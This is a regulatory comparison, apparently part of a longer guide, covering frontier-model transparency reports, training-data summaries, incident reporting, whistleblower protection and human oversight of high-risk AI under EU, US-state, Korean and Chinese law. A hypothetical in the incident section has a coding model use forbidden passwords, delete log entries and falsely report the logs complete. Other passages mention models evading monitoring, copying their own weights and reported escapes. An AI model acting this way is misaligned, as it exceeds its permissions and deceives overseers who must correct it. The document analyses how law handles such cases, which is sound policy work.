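California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. Developers below the revenue threshold need to publish only this basic version, which takes little time or technical expertise to write.

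Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took to follow their safety framework. They can put all of this in a system card, a type of document that several companies published before the law required any disclosure.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has an almost identical rule, which applies from January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare companies. Illinois sets no later start date for release reports, so the basic ones are presumably due from January 2027 too. But the risk summaries cover assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't require until 2028, so a developer could argue that it has nothing to summarise before then. This argument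 would help the developer little, because California already requires the same summaries.

Two definitions limit how often developers must publish these reports. A developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. Each developer also describes in its own framework how it decides that an update is substantial enough to need a new report. A company that improves its model every few weeks therefore has some freedom to treat each update as minor.

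METR notes that in Europe, a signatory to the Code must publish a summary of its risk report "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company makes that judgement first. The public might never see a risk summary for a model between the EU and American compute thresholds, such as the 400-billion-parameter example used earlier.

### The EU's summary of training content

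Unlike the American frontier laws, the EU requires every provider of a GPAI model, including an open-source one, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents the summary mainly as a way to help people use rights they already have. For example, a novelist may want to know whether a company copied her books, or a forum user may want to know whether it scraped his posts.

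The form has three parts: general facts about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and the steps the provider took to respect copyright and remove illegal content. It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. For each type of data, such as text or images, the provider picks one of three very broad size ranges. The provider doesn't have to reveal the exact mix of sources.

The level of detail depends on the source:

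- Providers name the large public datasets they used.
- For scraped material, they describe their crawlers, the collection period and the kinds of site, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or the top 1,000.
- They disclose little about licensed data, because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts.
- They name other private datasets only if these are publicly known.
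- For synthetic data, they name the general-purpose models that generated it, if those models are on the market.

A provider that scraped two million domains would list 200,000 of them, and a photographer's small portfolio site would most likely be left out. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell people like her, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. If her pictures were on a large photo-sharing site, she might find that site on the list and still not know whether the provider used her work. The AI Office checks whether the provider has completed the form correctly but does not investigate individual works.

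### What goes only to regulators

Before a signatory to the Code places a GPAI model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a "safety and security model report". According to METR, the report must describe the model's architecture and capabilities, how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks, and what outside evaluators did. It must also justify the company's conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. American release reports have no equivalent of this justification. A developer in California must summarise its results but need not argue that they show the risks are acceptable.

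All GPAI providers, apart from some open-source ones, must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keeping these records up to date. The records cover matters such as the model's design, training process and energy use. Signatories keep a separate set for downstream providers.

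The American states instead require developers to report the risks from their own use of their models. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Such an assessment could cover the risk that a model writing the company's code gets round the controls on it. A developer that made no assessment that quarter has nothing to send. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office, whereas in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

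Gluck describes these summaries as part of the published release report, but under both statutes they go to the regulator and remain confidential. California exempts them from its public records law and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. New York's exemption cites a different section of the act from the one that contains the duty to submit the summaries, which looks like a drafting error.

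New York's regulator may share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies and must consider passing them to the attorney general. California's law expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but does not mention internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would normally see them.

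Large developers must also file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois that list their addresses, main owners and contact details. New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statements contain nothing about safety, but New York's regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" when it writes its rules, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

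### Notices and labels

Article 50 of the AI Act covers disclosure to people who may not know that AI is involved. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or metadata, on the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate.

These marks are meant for software to detect, so an ordinary viewer may not notice them. The Act requires deployers to add a visible or audible disclosure in fewer cases, mainly for deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. A newspaper need not disclose that AI wrote an article if a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Someone who posts a deepfake in a purely private capacity is not a deployer, so the Act does not require them to label it.

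Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, a grace period that has just ended. This grace period did not cover chatbot notices or deepfake labels. According to the law firm COBALT, companies don't have to mark content already in circulation before August, although the Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible.

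The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026, a month after a voluntary code of practice on marking appeared. The code is a useful reference, but according to the Omnibus, such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A regulator could still find that a company following the code has not complied.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, go further. Services must put visible or audible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead the public, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn their users, and people who post AI-generated content must declare it.

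Since January 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act has required companies to tell users in advance when a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI. Companies must also label generated output, and make the label clear to people when the output is hard to tell from reality.

### One release in Brussels and Sacramento

A hypothetical San Francisco company has annual revenue of $2 billion and has signed the EU Code. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, lets its staff use it from September 2026, and releases it as a chatbot in Europe and the United States on 15 December. It has already published its safety framework in California and filed it with the AI Office.

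| When | Document | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main training run | Notice that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | The Commission |
| Every three months | Summary of any assessment of internal-use risk | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Before 15 December | Safety and security model report | The AI Office, in confidence |
| Before 15 December | Summary of training content | The public |
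| By 15 December | Transparency report, including risk summaries | The public |
| From 15 December | Notice that the chatbot is AI; machine-readable marks on its output | Users; anyone with suitable detection software |
| After release, on request | Technical documentation | The AI Office |
| If necessary for assessing or reducing risk | Summary of the model report | The public |

California officials receive no special report on the day a model is released. They can read the same web page as everyone else. A resident of Brussels may learn more about the model's biological weapons tests from the Californian report published there than from anything EU law requires the company to publish. The AI Office sees a document explaining why the company considered the test results acceptable, but California officials have no right to see it.

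If the company delayed the European release until March, the EU model report and the training summary could also wait until then. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) calls for the summary before a model goes on the EU market, even if the model is already on sale elsewhere.

### Redaction

In all three states, a developer may redact its release reports on the same grounds as its safety framework, such as trade secrets and security, and must explain any redactions in the same way. No official approves the redactions beforehand.

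Release reports need to contain only summaries, which probably lets companies withhold more than the right to redact does. A developer must explain why it redacted a test score, but not why it left the score out of a summary. Only the ban on materially misleading statements limits what it can leave out.

Illinois auditors will see unredacted versions of everything a developer publishes under the act, but the state may see less. The act gives the attorney general and the emergency agency access to the audit report "with redactions", yet it also exempts unredacted copies in their possession from freedom of information requests, and it isn't clear how they would get such copies.

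The EU handles confidentiality in training summaries mainly through the template providers fill in. The Commission decided in advance which details providers could withhold, such as the mix of data, so providers have less need to argue for individual redactions.

### How complete the published documents are

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every training summary available by 12 January 2026. They found five, none from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the Commission published its form for these summaries in July 2025.

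Timing explains part of this. Older models have until August 2027 to publish a summary. New ones needed one straight away, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission could not request information until August 2026. The count therefore shows what companies did before the Commission made requests about these summaries and when nobody could fine them.

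Blankvoort and colleagues also built a scoring system with 242 measures, including 46 on scraped data and 14 on user data. It rates how clear, complete, consistent and correct a summary is, and how easily people can find and understand it. An outsider can see whether a company left a field blank, but usually can't check whether its list of domains is accurate, because the training data is secret.

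The study of White House commitments described earlier also covered disclosure without enforcement, so both are weak evidence of how companies behave under SB 53. They do suggest that companies leave large gaps in what they disclose when nobody can make them publish.

### Public or confidential?

Some information is dangerous to publish, such as the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards or the stage of making a pathogen at which the model helps most. A regulator needs these details, and the AI Office can respond to them by testing the model or asking the provider to restrict it. Companies may also be franker in reports that journalists and rivals won't read, although they have less reason to be frank with an office that can fine them.

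Publishing disclosures lets anyone look for problems, whereas confidential disclosure depends on a few officials having the time and skill to notice them. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a small watchdog group made its allegation by comparing OpenAI's published framework with its published system card. If both documents had been confidential, the public might never have known there was a question, though publishing them did not settle it.

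The EU's approach is stronger if the AI Office reads the reports carefully and uses its powers. California's release reports protect better against an inattentive regulator. California's arrangement for internal use is the weakest, because the public can't read the summaries and the office that receives them has no power under SB 53 to order a change.

This matters most for models that a company uses but hasn't released. The company doesn't have to publish a release report for them, and the escapes during testing in July 2026 showed that a model can do damage outside the company even when no customer is involved. The internal-use summaries may be the only regular reports on such a model that anyone outside the company receives. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but doesn't require it to review these summaries.

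## Incident reports and whistleblowers

Safety frameworks and release reports describe what could go wrong with a model. Officials learn about actual incidents mainly from developers, when the law requires them to report, or from employees who choose to come forward. New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. All three states define an incident in the same way, so the shorter deadline covers the same events, and events outside the definition have no deadline in any of the three.

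### What companies must report, and when

The state laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The definition, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four events:

- Somebody accesses, changes or copies the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, leads to actual harm.
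- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its outcome. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

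Providers of high-risk systems report these incidents to national authorities under Article 73 of the Act. This requirement will matter more once the main duties for such systems begin in December 2027. Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk report to the AI Office under Article 55, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories. The Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't include.

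| Rule | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, GPAI models with systemic risk | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | AI Office | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | AI Office | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | AI Office | 15 days |
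| AI Act, Article 73, high-risk systems | The results in the Act's definition | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York | Same definition | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
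| Illinois | Same definition | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Safety incidents, through the results of risk management | Science ministry | None for individual incidents |
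| China, Interim Measures | Illegal content and illegal use of the service | The competent authorities | No fixed period |

The deadlines also differ in when they start. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a word the law doesn't define, so a developer could spend weeks establishing what happened before accepting that the period has begun. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

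A developer's first report to a state can be very short, with the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. On the state's form, the developer also indicates whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Amending the report later is optional. Signatories to the EU Code must report more. According to METR, they must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports explain the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. New York's regulator could use its rulemaking power to require similar follow-up.

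Accounts of the RAISE Act disagree because its text changed. The version that legislators first passed, which is on the New York State Senate website, defined a "safety incident" as a listed event that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul's counter-proposal followed California, allowing 15 days to report and not requiring reports of a mere suspicion. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the reference to reasonable belief. The replacement text, which the New York State Senate published in January 2026, keeps both but adopts California's definition of an incident. New York therefore requires faster reports than California does, but probably on a narrower set of events than its first version covered.

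*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) states that as of May 2026 only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports. This overlooks China, where Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires providers to report illegal content and users' illegal activities. But the Chinese duty mostly concerns the content a service produces and how people misuse it, so it may not cover a dangerous model that has not yet produced anything illegal. South Korea's duty to monitor safety incidents is closer in subject to the American rules, though it sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident. Schwab and colleagues found that in many other countries, reporting duties come from older rules for businesses such as online platforms and supervised financial firms, and rarely apply to the company that built the model.

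### Stolen weights and no known victim

Suppose a large American developer discovers on a Monday that intruders copied the weights of its best model the week before. The company sells the model in Europe and all three states. It doesn't know who the intruders are and knows of no injury.

If the company has signed the EU Code, it must report the theft to the AI Office within five days. If it hasn't signed, its duty is less clear. The Act's definition covers only harms, and nobody has suffered one yet, unless the theft itself counts as "serious harm to property". The AI Office could cite the Code as evidence that the definition includes stolen weights, but the company could reply that it never accepted the Code.

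California does not require a report, because the theft has not resulted in death or bodily injury. For the same reason, New York and Illinois will not require one once their laws take effect in January, despite their shorter deadlines.

The rule on catastrophic risk also does little to cover the theft of model weights. Its $1 billion threshold includes intangible property, and the weights of a leading model could easily be worth more than that. But the loss must come from the model's own conduct, so a human copying the weights wouldn't count.

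If the police then warned the company that the thieves planned to use the model in an attack, the 24-hour rule still wouldn't apply. It covers only a *critical safety incident* that poses an imminent danger, and the theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident. Any sensible company would call the authorities anyway. Separate laws on data breaches, or on what listed companies must tell investors, might also require it to disclose the theft, though not necessarily to the officials who deal with AI.

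If someone uses the stolen model to injure a person six months later, the theft becomes reportable. But the company would have to learn of the injury and connect it to its model, which would be running on a computer it can't monitor.

### A model that deceives its developer

Now suppose nobody steals anything. The company's engineers use the model to write code, and it starts deleting log entries that show it using passwords it was told not to use. It reports that the logs are complete. An engineer notices after two days and shuts the model down before it does any damage.

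California can require a report in this case even though nobody is hurt, because the model deceived its developer to defeat monitoring during ordinary work. The episode must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the company assesses first. A company that regards the deleted logs as a harmless bug could decide it has nothing to report, and officials might never hear of the decision.

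The exception for tests arguably covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. If evaluators set up a situation to find out whether the model would tamper with its logs, the result isn't reportable. On that reading, the exception doesn't apply if the model tampers with its logs on its own initiative while they are testing its skill at chemistry.

In the EU, the same episode is probably not a serious incident, because it led to none of the listed harms. It would have been one for a signatory if the model had copied its own weights out of the company.

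| Rule | Stolen weights, no known injury | Deceptive model, no harm yet |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Report within 5 days | Probably no report, unless there is a serious security breach |
| AI Act, for a provider that hasn't signed | Unclear, probably no report | Probably no report |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No report unless a high-risk system causes a listed harm | Same |
| California | No report | Report within 15 days if catastrophic risk has materially increased |
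| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | No report | Report within 72 hours on the same condition |
| South Korea | No immediate report; may appear in the results sent to the ministry | Same |
| China | Not covered by the generative AI measures; cybersecurity rules may apply | Not covered unless illegal content or use is involved |

A company that operates in both the EU and the United States would report the theft only to EU authorities and the deception only to US authorities, so each would miss an event that the other considers urgent.

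### What the triggers miss

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps more systematically. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, drawing on rules in fields such as public health and finance. They then applied these to ten documented incidents and varied the facts to see when the answer would change. Under the criteria, five cases warranted escalation, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three warranted no international response. They used the difficult cases to examine the AI Act and SB 53.

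Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses, whereas aviation rules require investigators to look into them without assigning blame. Sidhu and colleagues also note that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. In one near miss, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was modest, but criminals could have done much more harm with the tokens.

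Another gap is small incidents that add up. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making roughly 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. One image might rank as a moderate harm, but the harm from the whole series was severe. Neither SB 53, which applies its thresholds to single incidents, nor the AI Act requires companies to combine related cases. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act does require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

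The third gap concerns irreversible harm. Gomez and colleagues would treat permanent harm as a separate reason to escalate. The AI Act mentions irreversibility only for critical infrastructure, where a disruption must be both serious and irreversible, which makes reporting less likely. A three-day power cut that engineers fully repair may not qualify under that heading, though it would be reportable if it led to a death or another listed harm.

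Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single conversation counts as the incident. The researchers suggest that companies track such rates and report an abnormal rise, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Regulators would first have to agree on categories and baselines, or each developer would choose its own.

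Ten cases judged by one research team can't show how often the laws fail. The paper also makes two mistakes. It says that stolen weights count under SB 53 if they cause property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower chapter, and the reporting duty is narrower. It also calls California's rule on deceptive models the only current trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, but the EU Code's five-day rule for stolen weights doesn't require it either. Schwab and colleagues report the same three gaps in their study of twenty jurisdictions, but the two papers share authors, so this is weaker support than an independent study would provide.

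Still, the legal texts themselves have gaps. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI has since said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

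The main argument against wider reporting triggers is that they would produce too many reports. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitors already generate many alerts for staff to check, and that a small state office could overlook a serious case among hundreds of near misses. This is a reasonable objection to reporting every close call but a poor reason to leave out stolen weights, because such thefts should be rare and a developer that finds one will know it matters.

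### Reports from outside the company, and what the public sees

Reporting duties work only if somebody notices the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. All three states also let the public report critical safety incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The EU Code requires signatories to tell downstream companies and users how to report incidents.

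The states exempt individual reports from public records requests but will publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports in the EU go to different authorities and that no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that a rise in incident counts can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that people report more. The counts are also hard to interpret because one entry can cover many cases. For one question about chatbots and self-harm, they found two matching entries in a public database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Those twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few described whole groups of users.

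### Protection for employees

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to act.

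This could partly make up for the narrow definition of an incident. In the stolen-weights case, the company has no duty to report, but a member of its safety team who reasonably believes that the theft creates such a danger could tell the attorney general. An engineer who works on the chatbot's design has weaker protection. METR explains that California's general employment law protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but the company's silence about the theft doesn't breach SB 53.

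Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Whoever files a report gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors receive the reports at least quarterly, except any accused of wrongdoing. If a covered employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can issue an injunction while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

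The Illinois General Assembly copied most of this, including the anonymous channel, and added the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It left out California's provisions on proof, injunctions and fees, so an employee would presumably rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act for remedies. Illinois also amended that act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. The new clause doesn't specify a recipient, so METR suggests it may extend to disclosures to the press or the public, which California's special protection doesn't cover.

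Illinois's text exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from freedom of information requests. This is a worrying drafting error, because the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably interpret the exemption as legislators intended, but an employee deciding whether to write to the state might not want to rely on that.

New York's final text has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on general employment law.

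The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes public, for example after the authorities fail to act on a report. METR notes that employees have enforceable protection if EU law governs their contracts. An engineer in San Francisco will usually have only the Code, whose signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. The engineer can still use the AI Office's online reporting tool, but would probably have to rely on California law to challenge a dismissal.

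## Duties for high-risk systems and human oversight

The duties covered so far fall mostly on companies that train large models. The rules on high-risk systems apply mainly to companies such as a small software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applications. The EU AI Act will require such a firm to manage risks, check its data, keep records, design for human oversight and assess its own compliance before it sells the tool, but these duties do not apply yet.

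### How a use becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act because of product-safety law or because its use is on a list. For products, the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples.

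The Omnibus clarified that AI that only adds convenience, saves energy or speeds up service is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody's health or safety. For example, software that detects a hand between lift doors is a safety component, but software that tells people which lift will arrive first is not. A product also no longer qualifies if it needs an outside assessment only for something like radio interference.

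Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, is more specific than the names of its eight areas suggest. It covers credit scoring but not financial fraud detection, and software that identifies a face in a crowd but not software that only confirms that the person holding a phone is its owner.

South Korea's list of high-impact uses overlaps with the EU's, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* shows.

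| Area | EU, Annex III | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks, monitoring staff | Employment decisions with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations |
| Education | Admission, grading and exam monitoring at all levels | Student evaluation up to secondary school |
| Credit and insurance | Credit scores; pricing of life and health insurance | Loan screening and similar evaluations |
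| Infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, water, gas, heating and electricity | Energy, drinking water, nuclear materials, transport |
| Health | Eligibility for care; emergency triage; medical devices through the product route | Health care systems and medical devices |
| Police and biometrics | Several police uses; identifying or categorising people; emotion recognition | Biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests |
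| Other public decisions | Benefits, asylum and visas, courts, elections | Decisions by public bodies that affect the public |

In South Korea, a system on the list is covered only if it could also significantly affect, or endanger, people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The government can add new areas by presidential decree, while the European Commission can add new uses only within the EU's eight existing areas. A risky use in an area such as private housing might therefore need new EU legislation.

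The EU classifies a system by the use its provider intends. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, under the Commission's draft guidelines a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, and a company can't avoid that classification by arguing that a person makes the final decision. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter is still a recruitment tool.

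### The exemption for narrow tasks

A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
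- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate them. A program that puts every CV into the same layout could probably qualify, but it would lose the exemption if it also scored the applicants, because that is profiling. Most of the hiring and credit tools that people worry about are therefore not exempt. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

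Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market, show it to national authorities on request, and enter the system in an EU database. Under the Omnibus, the database entry must still name the condition the provider relies on, but no longer has to summarise why the system meets it, as Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act shows. The change saves a company perhaps an hour of work, but makes doubtful claims much harder for journalists and trade unions to spot.

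The European Commission missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on classifying high-risk systems. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, with comments open until 23 July. The draft includes examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk.

### Risk, data and records

The software firm with the ranking tool must start with risk management and continue it for as long as the tool is in use. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them through design where possible, and otherwise through controls, information and training for its customers. The main risk is presumably unfair rejection, for example of women who have taken a career break.

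Before the sale, the firm must test the tool against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", and under the Act the firm decides what that means, much as frontier developers do under the Code of Practice. The firm has to consider only risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it does not have to consider, for example, a customer's decision to hire fewer people.

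Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the system. A tool trained on job applications to German engineering firms, for example, may be poor at assessing applicants for shop jobs in Spain. The system's provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent and correct them.

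Checking for bias can require data that privacy law protects most strictly. To find out whether the tool marks down disabled applicants, the firm needs to know which applicants are disabled. The Act allows the firm to use such data in exceptional cases, if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do. The firm must limit access to the data, must not pass it on, and must delete it after correcting the bias. Originally, this permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extended it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI, but did not oblige them to look for bias.

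The firm must also write technical documentation before the sale and keep it for ten years. This includes details of the system's design, data, test results and oversight measures. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended this option to slightly larger ones.

The system must record events automatically so that somebody can later reconstruct what went wrong. The provider must keep any logs under its control for at least six months. Logs for remote biometric identification must also record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

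Customers get instructions for use that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The instructions must also explain how to oversee the system.

### What oversight the design must allow

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the design must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

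- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

If the ranking tool showed only a score of 43 out of 100, it would be hard to reconcile with this list, because a recruiter couldn't interpret the number or notice that it was odd. A better design would show which parts of the application lowered the score and let the recruiter move the applicant up without the software firm's permission.

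The list covers what the overseer is able to do. Whether anyone does it depends on the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who can override the system but has only thirty seconds per application can exercise little oversight in practice.

The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose competent overseers, so the change should have more practical effect outside the oversight of those systems.

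South Korea's equivalent is much shorter. Article 34 of its AI Basic Act requires companies that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, to ensure human management and supervision, but doesn't list what a supervisor must be able to see or stop. It also requires a plan for explaining the AI's results, including the criteria behind them, which would help a supervisor as well as the person affected. The National AI Committee can add other duties.

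### Two people for a biometric match

The EU has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

The word "separately" matters because a second check is less useful if it relies on the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one false match in a hundred gets past both. If the second checker sees that a colleague has approved the match and simply agrees, one in ten still gets through. Independence is hard to achieve when both people look at the same blurred photograph, so the real rate is likely to fall between these two figures.

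The rule doesn't cover other biometric systems, such as those that claim to recognise emotions. It also has a large exception for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which can skip the second check where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the safeguard from some of the people who need it most. The ordinary requirements of Article 14 still apply in these cases.

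### Does a human check catch the errors?

Article 14 relies on people who can override a system to do so when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much, makes them less likely to. The Act requires a design that lets overseers remain "aware" of this tendency, but a recruiter who knows about it can still approve a ranking without reading it after reviewing many others that day.

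*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to tell when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Testing for compliance will also be complex. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

An example shows why the obvious measures don't work. Suppose the ranking tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A recruiter who accepts all of them without looking is still right 95% of the time. A more active recruiter who catches 20 of the errors but overturns 30 correct recommendations leaves the company with 60 wrong decisions, ten more than if nobody had checked.

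In general, if *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns, the check reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

With *e* at 5% and *c* at 40%, *f* has to stay below about 2.1%. The condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change wrongly. The condition also counts all mistakes equally, though some are worse than others. Interviewing an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour, while rejecting a suitable one may deprive that person of a job, so a company could reasonably accept interviewing more unsuitable applicants to avoid rejecting suitable ones.

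A company could measure *c* and *f* by mixing in applications for which it already knows the right answer, but Article 14 doesn't require this. Without such a test, a regulator can still check that the override button exists, that staff attended a training course and that someone wrote an oversight procedure. This is useful evidence, but a company could produce it even if its overseers never caught a mistake.

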